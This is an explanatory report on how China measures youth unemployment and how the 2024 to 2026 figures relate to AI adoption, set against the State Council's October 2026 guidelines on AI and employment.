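# Youth unemployment and AI adoption in China before the October 2026 employment guidelines

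## The October 2026 guidelines and the figures reported with them

On 23 October 2026 China's central government published guidelines on artificial intelligence (AI) and jobs. They are document No. 29 of 2026 from the General Office of the State Council, which issues documents on behalf of China's cabinet. Their title translates roughly as "Opinions on adapting to the development of AI technology and helping to build an employment-friendly mode of development". The text is dated 16 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Tells Firms to Pair AI Adoption With Support for Affected Workers* (2026). In an "opinions" document the central government sets a direction and leaves most of the detail to ministries and local governments.

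The State Council's stated aim is to have AI create jobs, improve existing ones and help people start businesses, while slowing the loss of jobs to AI. The guidelines set out 18 tasks in six areas, from job creation to early warning of employment risks, according to a Chinese-language summary by the state news agency Xinhua, *国务院办公厅印发《关于适应人工智能技术发展助力构建就业友好型发展方式的意见》* (2026). That summary does not mention young people or graduates, but the State Council wants AI training programmes for groups including recent graduates, migrant workers and the unemployed, according to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026).

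Officials had been working on such a document since at least 27 January, when the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security announced that it was drafting new employment policies, including one on AI's effect on the job market, as Li reported in *China drafts policies to buoy job market amid tech, trade shift* (2026). A vice minister, Li Zhong, announced an initiative on AI and employment on 10 October, according to Xinhua's *China to launch initiative to boost employment amid AI advances* (2026). If the October guidelines are the document being drafted in January, as seems likely, the rise in youth unemployment over the summer of 2026 did not prompt the drafting, though it may have made the finished text look more urgent.

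### The five figures

Five figures give the setting in which the guidelines appeared. Three concern the labour market and the wider economy, and two concern AI.

| Figure | Value | Date it refers to | Body behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youth unemployment rate (urban, ages 16 to 24, without students) | 18.0%, after 18.9% in August | September 2026 | National Bureau of Statistics (NBS) |
| Graduating class | 12.7 million | 2026 | Ministry of Education |
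| Growth of gross domestic product (GDP) | 4.6% on a year earlier | First three quarters of 2026 | NBS |
| Core AI industry | Over 1.2 trillion yuan | 2025 | "Official figures", no agency named |
| Larger manufacturers using AI | Over 30% | End of 2025 | None named |

The NBS published the September youth rate on 21 October, two days before the guidelines came out. The rate had fallen 0.9 percentage points from August, according to China News Service's *国家统计局公布9月份分年龄组失业率数据* (2026). "Nearly one in five" therefore fits August better than September, when the share was between one in six and one in five. The September rate was 7.4% for people aged 25 to 29 and 3.9% for those aged 30 to 59, so young people in the urban labour force were more than four times as likely to be unemployed as those in the oldest group. The rate for all ages was 5.2%, and Xinhua's *China's job market remains stable as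 urban unemployment rate falls* (2026) led with stability.

*China's Youth Unemployment Hits Record High* (Cheng, 2026) is accurate only in a weak sense, because the August 2026 rate tied the previous peak of 18.9%, reached in August 2025, according to Porylo in *China Oct Youth Unemployment Slight Improvement*. The comparison also holds only within the current series. The NBS took students out of the sample after the old rate had passed 20%, a change mentioned in *China at risk of increased youth joblessness as labour distress spreads* (2026), a July article on the news site ChinaTechNews.

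The same article attributes the figure of 12.7 million graduates to the Ministry of Education. Beijing Review (2026) put the increase over 2025 at 480,000, or just under 4%, and called the total a record. The figure includes everyone due to finish their studies, and some of them go straight on to a further degree, so it overstates the number of job seekers. *China moves to bolster youth employment for the AI era* (Xinhua, 2026) nevertheless described all 12.7 million as about to join the workforce.

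"Slowing" growth means that output was still rising, but less quickly. On the Huashang news site, a headline beside the China News Service text on unemployment gave GDP growth of 4.6% for the first three quarters. Huanqiu's spring commentary *把握产业变革下的三重就业机遇* (2026) gives the government's target for the year as 4.5% to 5% and average growth over the previous three years as more than 5%. Growth was therefore within the target range but near the bottom.

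Both AI figures come from Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026), the agency's English report of 23 October, and their original sources are harder to trace. Xinhua credited the 1.2 trillion yuan (about 179 billion US dollars) and a count of more than 6,200 AI companies to "official figures". It gave no source for the share of manufacturers using AI. That share covers only firms with annual main business revenue of at least 20 million yuan, so it excludes small workshops.

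Two weeks earlier, on 10 October, Xinhua had reported the same 1.2 trillion yuan but put adoption above 80% "across key industries". Since the 80% and 30% rates came from the same agency in the same month, they must measure different things. Quoting either one as "AI adoption in China" without saying what it covers is likely to mislead.

### Who cited which figures

News coverage of the guidelines did not include all five figures. Xinhua's English report of 23 October gave the two AI figures but left out the youth unemployment rate, the number of graduates and GDP growth. Its Chinese summary of the same day contained no statistics. None of the five figures appears in Global Times' *China issues guidelines to boost AI-driven job creation, mitigate employment displacement risks* (2026) or in Yicai Global's coverage. Zhang and Fan (2026), in *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From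 AI Job Losses*, opened with employees whose jobs AI might take and what their employers should do for them. This coverage presented the guidelines as a policy for people who already have jobs and said little about graduates who cannot find a first one.

The one hiring figure Xinhua included was a 789.47% rise in new AI-related job postings on Maimai, a networking and recruitment platform, from January to July compared with a year earlier. The figure covers a single platform and is given without a starting number, and growth from a small base can produce a very large percentage. Any postings that require years of experience would also do little for new graduates.

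Coverage published before the guidelines did discuss youth joblessness, graduates, growth and AI together. The fullest example is from July, when *China at risk of increased youth joblessness as labour distress spreads*, on ChinaTechNews, cited a youth unemployment rate of 14.9% for June, the 12.7 million graduates and weaker than expected second-quarter growth, and discussed the threat of AI to entry-level jobs. Zhaopeng Xing, an economist at the bank ANZ, predicted in the article that the rate would approach 20% within two months. It reached 18.9%, so the forecast was roughly right. This gives some support to Xing's reading of the seasonal pattern, but little to any particular explanation of the causes, because the rate had been just as high in August 2025.

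Other reports described some of these conditions together. In June, *As millions graduate, China urges SOEs, internet firms to offer more jobs* (Nurmamat, 2026) described a record class entering a relatively weak job market. (SOEs are state-owned enterprises.) Huang, in the *South China Morning Post*, covered the State Council's employment-first plan for 2026 to 2030 and described falling investment and retail sales and growing pressure on graduates and migrant workers. In May, Semafor had written about the tension between Beijing's push to spread AI and a strained labour market. It also cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that large employers had warned a vice premier about AI's possible effect on their workforces.

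Some of the five figures come from labour-market reporting in the summer and early autumn, and the rest come from Xinhua's report on the day of release. Combining them is reasonable, and the government itself had come close to doing so. Caixin Global's (2026) June summary of the employment-first plan included both sluggish youth hiring and the rapid advance of AI among the challenges behind it, and Global Times described the October guidelines as in line with that plan. But listing both as challenges does not show that one causes the other. The main problem the planners identified was a widening mismatch between workers' skills and employers' needs, which could exist with or without AI.

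### People looking for work and firms using AI

The labour force consists of people who have a job or are looking for one. It excludes full-time students who don't want a job yet and graduates who have given up looking. The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force without a job, so these exclusions make a large difference at young ages. In an invented group of 100 city residents aged 16 to 24, 65 are studying, five are neither working nor looking for work, and 30 are in the labour force. At an unemployment rate of 18%, five or six of the 100 are unemployed. Saying that "nearly one in five young people is jobless" would overstate that number about threefold.

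A new entrant is a person looking for a first regular job, usually after leaving school or university. Displacement here means the loss of a job because AI does the work, or the loss of a vacancy that would otherwise have opened. AI could therefore displace new entrants without anyone being dismissed, if employers give junior work to software and stop recruiting. There is no record of the jobs that employers decided not to advertise, so researchers have to infer these losses by comparing hiring with what it would probably have been.

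An AI exposure score estimates how much of an occupation's work AI could do or change, not how many jobs it has displaced. Researchers at Peking University, for example, treat research and development, data analysis and content creation as highly exposed occupations. Because the score applies to the whole occupation, a data analyst whose company has never bought an AI tool gets the same score as one whose company has automated half the department. Junior analysts with the same score may lose their jobs or become more productive in them. 李 and 王 (2026) review research on AI, employment and inequality in *人工智能技术进步如何影响不平等* and list several conditions that affect whether exposure leads to job losses: whether firms adopt the technology, which tasks it replaces and which it supports, what skills workers have, how firms reorganise, and what institutions and markets surround them.

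The five figures measure different populations, which is the main obstacle to inferring a cause from them. The unemployment rate, which comes from a household survey, and the graduate total both describe people. The AI figures describe firms, covering the value or output of AI companies and the number of factories that have adopted the technology. GDP growth measures the output of the whole economy. None of the five figures records vacancies or hires, which directly link firms with young job seekers.

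AI adoption raises youth unemployment only if firms use AI for work that junior staff would have done and then open fewer entry-level jobs, instead of expanding or giving juniors other tasks. The young people who miss out must also stay unemployed, since those who find other work or leave the labour force are not counted as unemployed. Any of these steps may not follow from adoption. For example, a factory that installs AI to spot defects is among the 30% even if it recruits more people the following year.

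The adoption figure also covers only manufacturing, so it leaves out banks, software companies, shops and media firms, where many graduates hope to work. It refers to the end of 2025, nine months before the latest youth unemployment rate. A larger graduating class and weaker growth could have kept that rate high even without AI. The August peak was no higher in 2026 than in 2025, but AI could still have had an effect that other changes offset.

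Close observers of the Chinese labour market are cautious about linking AI to youth unemployment, but they do not dismiss the connection. Xing blamed both weak domestic demand and AI adoption, without saying how much each contributed. Cai Fang, a member of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called AI's impact on employment highly uncertain, Yicai Global reported, and argued for preparing institutions before the impact arrives. In August 2026, 李 and 王 called for better measurement of actual AI adoption and for research on how the reorganisation of firms affects young and junior workers. Both requests are relevant to the gap between the two sets of figures.

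How many of the young people who were unemployed in September 2026 would have had a job if Chinese firms had not adopted AI?

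## How China measures youth unemployment

The National Bureau of Statistics (NBS) calculates the youth unemployment rate from a monthly household survey, not from job-centre registers or employers' records. It described the method in detail in its 2022 survey rules, *劳动力调查制度*. According to a summary of the 2026 rules, the survey still uses monthly home visits in cities and villages.

### Who takes part in the survey

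Each month interviewers visit about 340,000 households across mainland China, roughly 254,000 in urban areas and 85,000 in rural ones. To select them, the NBS first draws about 21,000 neighbourhoods and villages, with larger ones more likely to be chosen, and then draws 16 households in each. A household takes part for two months, leaves the survey for ten, and returns for two more. Half of the sample therefore stays the same from one month to the next, so chance differences between samples have less effect on changes in the rate.

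Interviewers record everyone living in the home at the start of the 10th of the month, wherever their official household registration is, so migrant workers count as part of the population of the city they live in. The sample also includes dormitories, but not barracks, prisons, or the dormitories of primary and secondary schools. University students living on campus can therefore appear in it.

The NBS aims to measure the overall urban unemployment rate to within 2% of its value, at 90% confidence, which is about 0.1 percentage points either way when the rate is 5.2%. The 2022 rules set no such target for age groups. Only a small part of the sample is both aged 16 to 24 and in the labour force, so the youth rate must be less precise. A monthly change of a few tenths of a point may be noise.

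### Employed, unemployed or neither

The survey follows International Labour Organization (ILO) standards and divides everyone aged 16 and over into the employed, the unemployed and people outside the labour force, according to a briefing by NBS spokesman Fu Linghui covered by Kankanews (2023). Interviewers classify people by asking first about work and then about job search.

Interviewers first ask whether the person worked for pay for at least one hour during the reference week, normally the 3rd to the 9th of the month. An hour of odd jobs is enough. Interviewers then ask anyone who did no paid work whether they were away from a job. People on sick leave, holiday or maternity leave count as employed. Workers sent home because business is slow also count if they expect to return within a month of leaving or still receive wages. So do people who did an hour of unpaid work in a relative's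 business.

Only people who answer no to all of these questions can be counted as unemployed. They must also have looked for work in the past three months, or be waiting for a job that starts within the next three, and be able to start a suitable job within two weeks. Browsing job advertisements or asking a friend for an introduction counts as looking. The availability test is also easy to meet, since the NBS tells interviewers to record a yes unless something like medical treatment or a new baby rules out work. Whether someone is classed as unemployed or outside the labour force therefore probably depends mostly on the job search question.

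The table applies the 2022 rules to some invented cases.

| Person aged 22 living in a city | Status |
|---|---|
| Delivered food for three hours in the reference week, wants a full-time job | Employed |
| Helped unpaid in a parent's shop for two hours | Employed |
| Sent applications last month, could start next week | Unemployed |
| Has graduated and is preparing for a civil service recruitment exam, could start next week | Unemployed |
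| Has graduated and is preparing to resit the postgraduate entrance exam, has not looked for work | Outside the labour force |
| Stopped applying four months ago, would take a job if one came up | Outside the labour force |

The rules list preparation for a recruitment exam as a form of job search, but not preparation for further study. Shao and Dong (2024), in *如何理解青年失业率统计口径调整？*, a note for the brokerage Guosen Securities, use the postgraduate exam candidate as an example of a graduate without work who is not counted as unemployed.

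The NBS rules for 2025 keep the one-hour question and the question about looking for work in the past three months. They also list two items that were not in the 2022 questionnaire: whether the person is a full-time student and whether they have looked for work in the past month. The published summary does not specify which period is now used to classify someone as unemployed. If it is one month, a person who last looked for work six weeks ago would no longer be counted as unemployed.

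### The formula and a worked example

The formula is short:

unemployment rate = unemployed ÷ (unemployed + employed)

The youth unemployment rate covers only about a third of young urban residents, according to counts that Fu gave for May 2023. China had more than 96 million urban residents aged 16 to 24, and over 33 million of them had entered the labour market. More than 26 million had jobs and some 6 million were looking for work, according to Xinhua's *China's job market remains stable in May* (2023). Xinhua's English report omits the word "urban", but later NBS figures make clear that the 96 million includes only urban residents.

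China Daily reported an official rate of 20.8% for that month. Dividing 6 million by 33 million gives only 18% because Fu's counts were rounded down. A rate of 20.8% implies about 6.9 million unemployed, which fits the Chinese wording of the count, "600多万" (six million and something).

| May 2023, urban, ages 16 to 24 | Millions (approximate) | Share of labour force | Share of age group |
|---|---|---|---|
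| Employed | 26.1 | 79% | 27% |
| Unemployed | 6.9 | 21% | 7% |
| Outside the labour force | 63 | – | 66% |
| Total | 96 | – | 100% |

The same 6.9 million people were about a fifth of the young labour force and about one in 14 of the age group. Journalists often mistake the first share for the second. The Standard's *Quite a job working out statistics* took the June 2023 rate to mean that more than one in five mainlanders aged 16 to 24 were jobless, and a headline on Deutsche Welle's Chinese site in September 2025 described nearly a fifth of China's young people as unemployed.

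In May 2023, the urban unemployment rate was 20.8% for ages 16 to 24, 4.1% for ages 25 to 59 and 5.2% overall. Leaving aside workers aged 60 and over, these rates imply that young people made up about 6.6% of the urban labour force and roughly a quarter of the unemployed. Zhang Dandan, an economist at Peking University, mistakenly put their share of the unemployed at 6% to 7% in *As a Small Part of China's Jobs Market, High Youth Unemployment* (2023), which is evidently their share of the labour force. Because that share is so small, a rise of four percentage points in the youth rate adds less than 0.3 points to the overall rate, so the government can truthfully report a stable job market while a large part of a graduating class is looking for work.

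### The suspension of 2023 and the new series

The worked example uses the old definition, which counted students in the labour force if they had a part-time job or were looking for one. Xinhua's *China's surveyed urban unemployment rate at 5.3 pct in H1* (2023) reported a youth rate of 21.3% on that basis in June 2023, against 4.1% for ages 25 to 59. It was the third record in a row. On 15 August the NBS suspended publication before releasing the July figure, which would probably have been higher still because new graduates were entering the market, according to Fortune (2023). The NBS continued the survey.

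According to Global Times, Fu's reason was that more than 65 million of the 96 million people in the age group were students, whose main task is to study, and that opinions differed on whether students looking for work before graduation belonged in the labour force statistics. The new series followed on 17 January 2024. Kang Yi, the head of the NBS, argued in remarks published by Kankanews that the old rate had mixed students looking for part-time work with graduates who needed a job. The NBS also began to publish a rate for people aged 25 to 29, excluding students, because many 24-year-olds have only just graduated and are still choosing a job, while most people have settled by 29.

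The first figure on the new basis was 14.9%, for December 2023. Some of the drop from 21.3% was seasonal, since youth unemployment in China tends to fall in winter and rise in summer. The new definition's share of the drop is unknown. Economists told Bloomberg (2024) that the new rate was hard to judge without earlier figures on the same basis.

Critics suspected that the NBS had wanted a lower number. *Risks to China from unemployed youth rise* (2023), a briefing published a week after the suspension, called the timing suspicious, and China Digital Times, a site that follows Chinese censorship, later wrote that officials had revised the method to produce lower figures. The suspicion has some basis, because Fu had defended the survey as being in line with international standards in June 2023, two months before the suspension. Under the ILO's recommendations, a student who has no job, is looking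 for one and can start work counts as unemployed. Shao and Dong point out that the United States and the European Union follow the same principle. The new Chinese rate does not, so direct comparisons with American or European youth rates are unreliable.

But the official reason for excluding students is also defensible. Canada does not count full-time students looking for full-time work as unemployed, on the grounds that they could not really take the job. A rate without students is also better for studying who fails to find a first regular job. The lack of a period covered by both definitions is harder to defend, because no one outside the NBS can check how the change affected the rate.

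Excluding students lowers the unemployment rate only if students in the labour force have a higher unemployment rate than everyone else in it. Some 62 million people aged 16 to 24 were students in 2023, but most were neither working nor looking for work, so the rate had never included them. The NBS has not published figures for those who were, so the student numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 4 million of the 33 million people in the labour force in May 2023 were students. If 2 million of them were looking for work and 2 million had jobs, removing them would leave 4.9 million unemployed in a labour force of 29 million, and the rate would fall from about 21% to 16.9%. If only 400,000 were looking for work and 3.6 million had jobs, removing them would leave 6.5 million unemployed, and the rate would rise to 22.4%.

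The change probably also affected when the rate rises each year. Under the old definition, a final-year student who applied for jobs in May counted as unemployed in May. Now the same person is counted only after leaving university, which moves part of the increase into July and August. For both reasons, comparing the 21.3% rate in June 2023 with the 18.9% rate in August 2026 does not show whether young people's prospects have improved.

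According to Kang's figures, an average of about 34 million urban people aged 16 to 24 were not students in 2023. If that number has not changed much, the September 2026 rate of 18.0% means that at most about 6.1 million were unemployed, or about 6% of the age group. The actual number must be lower, because the rate covers only the labour force, and some of the 34 million are neither working nor looking for work.

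### People the rate leaves out

The unemployment rate excludes people who are neither working nor looking for work, including some whom most observers would call jobless. Economists call this hidden unemployment. When an unemployed graduate stops looking, they are no longer counted as unemployed or as part of the labor force, and the rate falls. If 1 million of the 6.9 million unemployed young people of May 2023 had stopped looking and nobody had found a job, the rate would have dropped from about 21% to 18.4%. So if AI reduces entry-level hiring and some young people stop looking as a result, the youth unemployment rate will understate the damage.

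Caixin's *More Young Chinese Are Giving Up on the Job Hunt, Study Says* (2025) described a growing number of young people in this position, using the term NEET, for people not in education, employment or training. The category is broader than hidden unemployment because it also includes people who are looking for work, ill or caring for a relative. The NBS could separate these groups, since its interviewers ask everyone who is not looking for work to give their main reason, and one possible answer is that they do not expect to find anything suitable. A monthly count of young people who gave that answer would be the most useful addition to the published rate.

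*Young people not in work* (2024), from Statistics Netherlands, similarly reports on "semi-unemployed" young people, who are looking for work or available for it, but not both. In 2023 there were 94,000 of them, compared with 149,000 unemployed and nearly 1.7 million employed. Counting the semi-unemployed as unemployed would raise the Dutch youth unemployment rate from about 8% to 12.5%. The Chinese proportions may be quite different, but the Dutch case shows that the group can be large even in a healthy labour market.

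The unemployment rate also leaves out people with only a few hours of work, because they count as employed. China's threshold is one paid hour a week. Statistics Netherlands uses the same threshold, and the ILO's standard is meant to capture all employment, however small. The threshold matters more in countries like China, where many young people drive for ride-hailing platforms or deliver meals between job applications. Under the 2022 rules, interviewers also asked employed people whether they wanted more hours and could start them within two weeks. The NBS therefore had the data to measure underemployment, but those answers do not affect the unemployment rate.

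A graduate who moves back to a home village is no longer counted in the urban figures. Interviewers also visit rural households, but the monthly rates cover only urban areas, and Inquirer's *China youth unemployment down in June* called the resulting picture incomplete. Fu defended the focus on cities because most non-farm jobs are there and respond more to the state of the economy. In Fu's view, the urban rate does not understate unemployment in the country as a whole. Fu may well be right, since almost anyone on a family farm can find an hour's work in a week, which is enough to count as employed. But the urban rate still leaves out graduates who are doing farm work because no company has replied to their applications.

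Other young people delay looking for work by staying in education. China Labour Bulletin (2022) reported in *青年就业的四个关注点* that 4.57 million people registered for that year's postgraduate entrance exam, 21% more than the year before, and about 1.24 million enrolled. The youth unemployment rate excludes those who enrol, because they are students, and those who fail and try again without looking for work, because they are outside the labour force. Some of these people want a research career and would have applied in any economy, so it would be wrong to count them all as hidden unemployed. But a weak job market makes another year of study more attractive, so the unemployment rate rises less than the shortage of jobs would suggest.

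### Zhang Dandan's estimate of 46.5%

In a July 2023 article on the website of the financial magazine Caixin, Zhang Dandan tried to estimate an upper limit for hidden unemployment. The article appeared on a Monday and was gone by Thursday, when Reuters reported on it in *Chinese professor says youth jobless rate might have hit 46.5%* (Woo and Zhang, 2023). An English translation is still available, titled *ACTUAL youth unemployment rate in China could be twice as high as official number*.

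Zhang used NBS data for March 2023. Of about 96 million urban people aged 16 to 24, 25.7 million were employed and 6.3 million unemployed, which gives the official rate of 19.7%. The other 64 million were outside the labour force. By Zhang's count 48 million of these were students, and the remaining 16 million were neither studying, working nor looking for work. Zhang then treated all 16 million as unemployed:

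(16 + 6.3) ÷ (16 + 6.3 + 25.7) = 22.3 ÷ 48 = 46.5%

(The English translation misprints 6.3 million as 630,000 and 25.7 million as 2,570,000, so its sum does not work.) Zhang presented the result as a maximum and wrote that most of the 16 million had chosen to "lie flat", living on their parents' money. Citing a 2021 household survey, Zhang added that about three quarters of young people lying flat after finishing their education were university graduates.

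The main objection, raised soon afterwards, was that economists do not generally count people as unemployed if they are not looking for work. A user of the social media site Weibo, whom Woo and Zhang quoted, made this point. Caixin's *Did China's Youth Jobless Rate Really Hit 46.5%?* (2023) also concluded that it had not, at least by the usual definition. The objection is correct and is not only about terminology, because the 16 million include people who are ill, are raising children or do not want a job, and more hiring would not bring all of them into work. However, Caixin's article wrongly described 46.5% of 16- to 24-year-olds as neither employed nor in school. Even on Zhang's assumption, that group was 22.3 million out of 96 million, or 23%.

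Another problem is that the 16 million young people counted as lying flat probably include some students whom Zhang's data failed to identify. Zhang counted 48 million students outside the labour force, while Kang later put the total number of students at nearly 62 million. Both figures can be right only if about 14 million students were working or looking for work in March 2023, and they would have made up 44% of the young labour force. The one-hour rule makes this more plausible, because a single tutoring session is enough to count a student as employed, but it is still hard to believe when many of the 62 million were in upper secondary school.

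Kang's totals suggest a smaller figure. They put 34 million non-students in the age group and 32 million people in the labour force. The number of non-students outside the labour force is therefore 2 million plus the number of students in it. If 3 million students were working or looking for work, 5 million non-students were outside the labour force, and counting all of them as unemployed would give a rate of about 31%. The 3 million is a guess, and only the NBS could provide the actual number.

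## Youth unemployment from 2024 to October 2026

The current series starts in December 2023, so by October 2026 it covered only three summers. The table gives the urban unemployment rate for people aged 16 to 24, excluding students, in the same five months of each year.

| Month | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Change from 2025 to 2026 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 13.2% | 14.5% | 14.9% | +0.4 |
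| July | 17.1% | 17.8% | 17.9% | +0.1 |
| August (peak) | 18.8% | 18.9% | 18.9% | 0.0 |
| September | 17.6% | 17.7% | 18.0% | +0.3 |
| October | 17.1% | 17.3% | 17.2% | −0.1 |

These are all NBS figures taken from press reports. Cheng Si's *China's youth unemployment maintains upward trend* (2025) gives the values for June to August 2025, and Porylo gives those for September and October. For 2024, the South China Morning Post's *China’s youth unemployment hits new high as fresh graduates flood market* gives the August peak, and Amwal Al Ghad's *China’s youth jobless rate dips in Oct. ’24* (2024) gives the autumn values. The June 2024 value is calculated from PolicyCN's *youth unemployment rate rise in July*, which reports a July rate of 17.1%, up 3.9 points from June.

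### The yearly cycle

The youth unemployment rate follows the academic year. It falls in spring as the previous summer's graduates find work or give up looking, and reaches its low around June, when the next class is still excluded as students. Even the June survey misses nearly all of the new class, because interviewers ask about work in the first third of the month and most universities hold their graduations later in June.

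Graduates who have left university and are looking for a job start to count as unemployed in July, and more join them in August. Fu, the NBS spokesman, attributed August's rise in the overall urban rate mainly to new graduates (滕, 2026, *国家统计局：8月全国城镇不包含在校生16-24岁劳动力失业率18.9%*). The youth rate then falls through the autumn as graduates find jobs. It also falls when they start a postgraduate degree, stop looking or take a few hours of delivery work, so the decline overstates how many have found the sort of job they wanted.

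Fan (2026), in *Youth Employment in China*, describes the summer peak as an "inverted U" and interprets it as a sign of frictional unemployment, which occurs while people look for work even when suitable jobs exist. That may explain much of the rise and fall, but it does not explain why about 15% of the young labour force is already unemployed in June, before the new graduates arrive.

There is a smaller bump after the Spring Festival, the lunar new year holiday, when many people change jobs. The holiday fell later in 2026 than in 2025. The rate was 16.9% in both February 2025 and March 2026, so the bump was probably about the same size and came later. Comparing one month with the same month a year earlier therefore doesn't show much on its own. The February 2026 rate was 16.1%, 0.8 points lower than a year earlier, and Caixin's *China Youth Jobless Rate Falls to 16.1%, Extending Decline*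 (2026) called it a bright spot. The March rate was higher than a year earlier, and Caixin's *China’s Youth Unemployment Rises After Six-Month Decline* (2026) described a fragile job market.

"Nearly one in five" describes the August 2026 peak of 18.9%, but it would fit August 2024 or August 2025 equally well. When the State Council published the guidelines, the latest available rate was 18.0%, for September (东方财富网, *国家统计局发布2026年9月份分年龄组失业率数据*, 2026). Interviewers had probably finished the October survey by then too. The October rate was 17.2%, closer to one in six, but it was not published until 18 November (东方财富网, *国家统计局发布2026年10月份分年龄组失业率数据*, 2026). Youth unemployment was therefore already falling when the guidelines appeared, so they can't have caused the fall.

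Zhaopeng Xing's July forecast was nearly 20%. 中央社's *法人：畢業潮加AI衝擊 中國青年失業率恐重返20%* (2026) described this as a possible return to 20%. The rate peaked about a point below that. The seasonal pattern alone would have given much the same forecast. Adding the summer rise of 2025 (4.4 points) to June's 14.9% gives 19.3%, and adding the rise of 2024 (5.6 points) gives 20.5%. The actual rise was 4.0 points, smaller than in either earlier year. The pressures Xing named, including AI adoption, may be real, but they did not make the summer rise unusually large.

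### Was 2026 worse than 2025?

Youth unemployment averaged 16.8% from June to October 2024, 17.2% in the same months of 2025, and 17.4% in 2026. The case for a worsening rests mostly on records for particular months, which are less informative than these averages because each record is the highest of only three values. June 2026 had the highest June rate in the series, as *China at risk of increased youth joblessness as labour distress spreads* noted, and July had the highest July rate, according to Caixin's *China’s Youth Jobless Rate Climbs to 17.9% in July* (2026). September also had its highest rate in the series.

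Youth unemployment was also about 0.2 points higher over the first ten months of 2026 than over the same months of 2025. The rate was 16.3% in January 2026. After rising in March, it fell to 16.3% in April (Ferreira, 2026, *China’s Youth Unemployment Eases in April*) and 15.6% in May (Sib-at, 2026, *China Youth Jobless Rate Falls to 11-Month Low*). The average for January to October 2026 was therefore 16.8%. For 2025, Fan gives a twelve-month average of 16.65%. The rate was 16.9% that November (The Star, 2025, *China’s jobless rate for young people eases to 16.9%*), and December's must have been between that and January's 16.3%, because the rate fell every month that winter. Excluding November and December leaves an average of about 16.6% for January to October 2025.

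That difference is small for this survey, whose target margin of about 0.1 points applies only to the overall urban rate. A sampling margin grows with √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the unemployment rate and n is the number of people in the sample. Moving from an overall rate of 5.2% to a youth rate of 18% multiplies the margin by about 1.7. Young people are also only about a fifteenth of the urban labour force, which multiplies it by nearly 4. If the survey only just meets its target, the youth rate has a margin of roughly 0.7 points either way, which is larger than every year-on-year change in the table's last column. The true margin is probably narrower, since the series moves quite smoothly, but a change of 0.1 points in July or October is not evidence that youth unemployment rose or fell.

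There is stronger evidence that youth unemployment stayed very high in 2026 than that it kept rising, though it perhaps rose slightly. The August rate only tied the record, and the October rate was slightly lower than a year earlier. The situation had worsened more clearly from 2024 to 2025, when the June rate rose by 1.3 percentage points and the July rate by 0.7. Most of the increase since 2024 had happened by July 2025, a month before the State Council launched AI Plus, its initiative to spread AI through the whole economy. The initiative is therefore an unlikely cause of that increase, but AI could still have contributed, since firms were already using it.

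The June low in youth unemployment rose from 13.2% in 2024 to 14.9% in 2026, while the August peak barely changed. The increase from June to August shrank from 5.6 points in 2024 to 4.4 in 2025 and 4.0 in 2026, even though the graduating class grew. The extra unemployment was therefore among young people who had left education before the new graduates arrived. Some of them are presumably graduates of previous years who never found a first regular job, and others left school without a degree. The published rates do not separate the two groups.

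The summer rise in this unemployment rate did not get larger, as it should have if hiring of new graduates had suddenly collapsed, whether because of AI or anything else. The remaining doubt is about hidden unemployment, because if more graduates now delay their job search or never begin one, the summer rise would shrink without any improvement in their prospects.

### Older workers and the official targets

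Unemployment among older workers follows a different calendar. It was highest in March and had settled by the summer.

| Month | 16 to 24 | 25 to 29 | 30 to 59 | All urban workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 17.3% | 7.2% | 3.8% | 5.1% |
| March 2026 | 16.9% | 7.7% | 4.3% | 5.4% |
| June 2026 | 14.9% | 7.1% | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| July 2026 | 17.9% | 7.2% | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| August 2026 | 18.9% | 7.5% | 3.9% | 5.3% |
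| September 2026 | 18.0% | 7.4% | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| October 2026 | 17.2% | 7.3% | 3.9% | 5.1% |

The October 2025 row comes from Chotimah (2025), *China Youth Jobless Rate Falls to 4-Month Low*. The age groups for March, June and July 2026 come from two Reuters articles, *China's youth jobless rate rises to 16.9% in March* (2026) and *China's youth jobless rate hits 11-month high in July* (2026).

Unemployment has risen most clearly among people aged 25 to 29. Their rate was 6.1% in December 2023, when The Standard reported the first figures of the new series. It was 6.8% in October 2024, 7.2% in October 2025 and 7.3% in October 2026. Over the same three Octobers, the rate for under-25s hardly changed. One plausible reason is that some people who left university in the difficult years after 2022 have turned 25 without finding steady work. Another is that more people now finish a master's degree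 at 25 or 26 and look for a first job then. In either case, the under-25 rate alone leaves out some of the people who are struggling to find a first job.

The unemployment rate for workers aged 30 to 59 was 3.9% in every month from July to October 2026, which Fu presented as a sign of stability in Xinhua's *China's job market remains stable, urban unemployment rate continues to fall* (2026). The rate was also 3.9% in December 2023. Caixin's *China's Core Workforce Unemployment Stays Near Record Highs* (2026) reported higher rates for this group in the spring, at 4.3% in March and 4.2% in April. Some of the spring increase came from people changing jobs around the holiday, and that effect faded.

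The government sets its employment targets for the workforce as a whole. For 2026 it wants to keep overall urban unemployment to a rough ceiling of around 5.5% and create more than 12 million urban jobs. Both targets are the same as in 2025, according to gov.cn (2025). The overall rate averaged 5.2% in the first ten months of both years. A five-year plan released in July 2026 adds goals of helping 25 million unemployed urban workers into new jobs and assisting 6.5 million people who have difficulty finding work. But *China at risk of increased youth joblessness as labour distress spreads* reported that the government had dropped its numerical five-year target for urban job creation for the first time in decades.

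None of these targets refers to young people, and changes in youth unemployment barely affect the overall rate. In 2026 the overall rate was higher in March than in August, when youth unemployment peaked.

With a rate of 3.9% for the 30 to 59 group, it is unlikely that Chinese firms were dismissing experienced staff in large numbers by autumn 2026 without those people finding other work. Some people could still have been losing jobs, since the adult rate can stay flat while people move from one industry to another, or into worse jobs with fewer hours. Fu acknowledged in September that employment in some industries had fallen over the year because of structural adjustment, while software and information technology services had added workers, according to 中国网's *中国发布丨国家统计局：8月份经济运行主要呈现“三稳两快”特点* (2026).

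Small changes in the adult rate also affect many people. If the population shares of 2023 still hold, around 400 million urban workers are aged 30 to 59. A rise of 0.1 points in their rate would put about 400,000 more people out of work, more than a rise of a full point in the youth rate would. Some groups also did less well than the stable average. The rate for migrant workers with rural registration was 4.8% in October 2026 (张, 2026, *10月失业率降到5.1%，就业大局稳住了*), compared with 4.5% in October 2025 (gov.cn).

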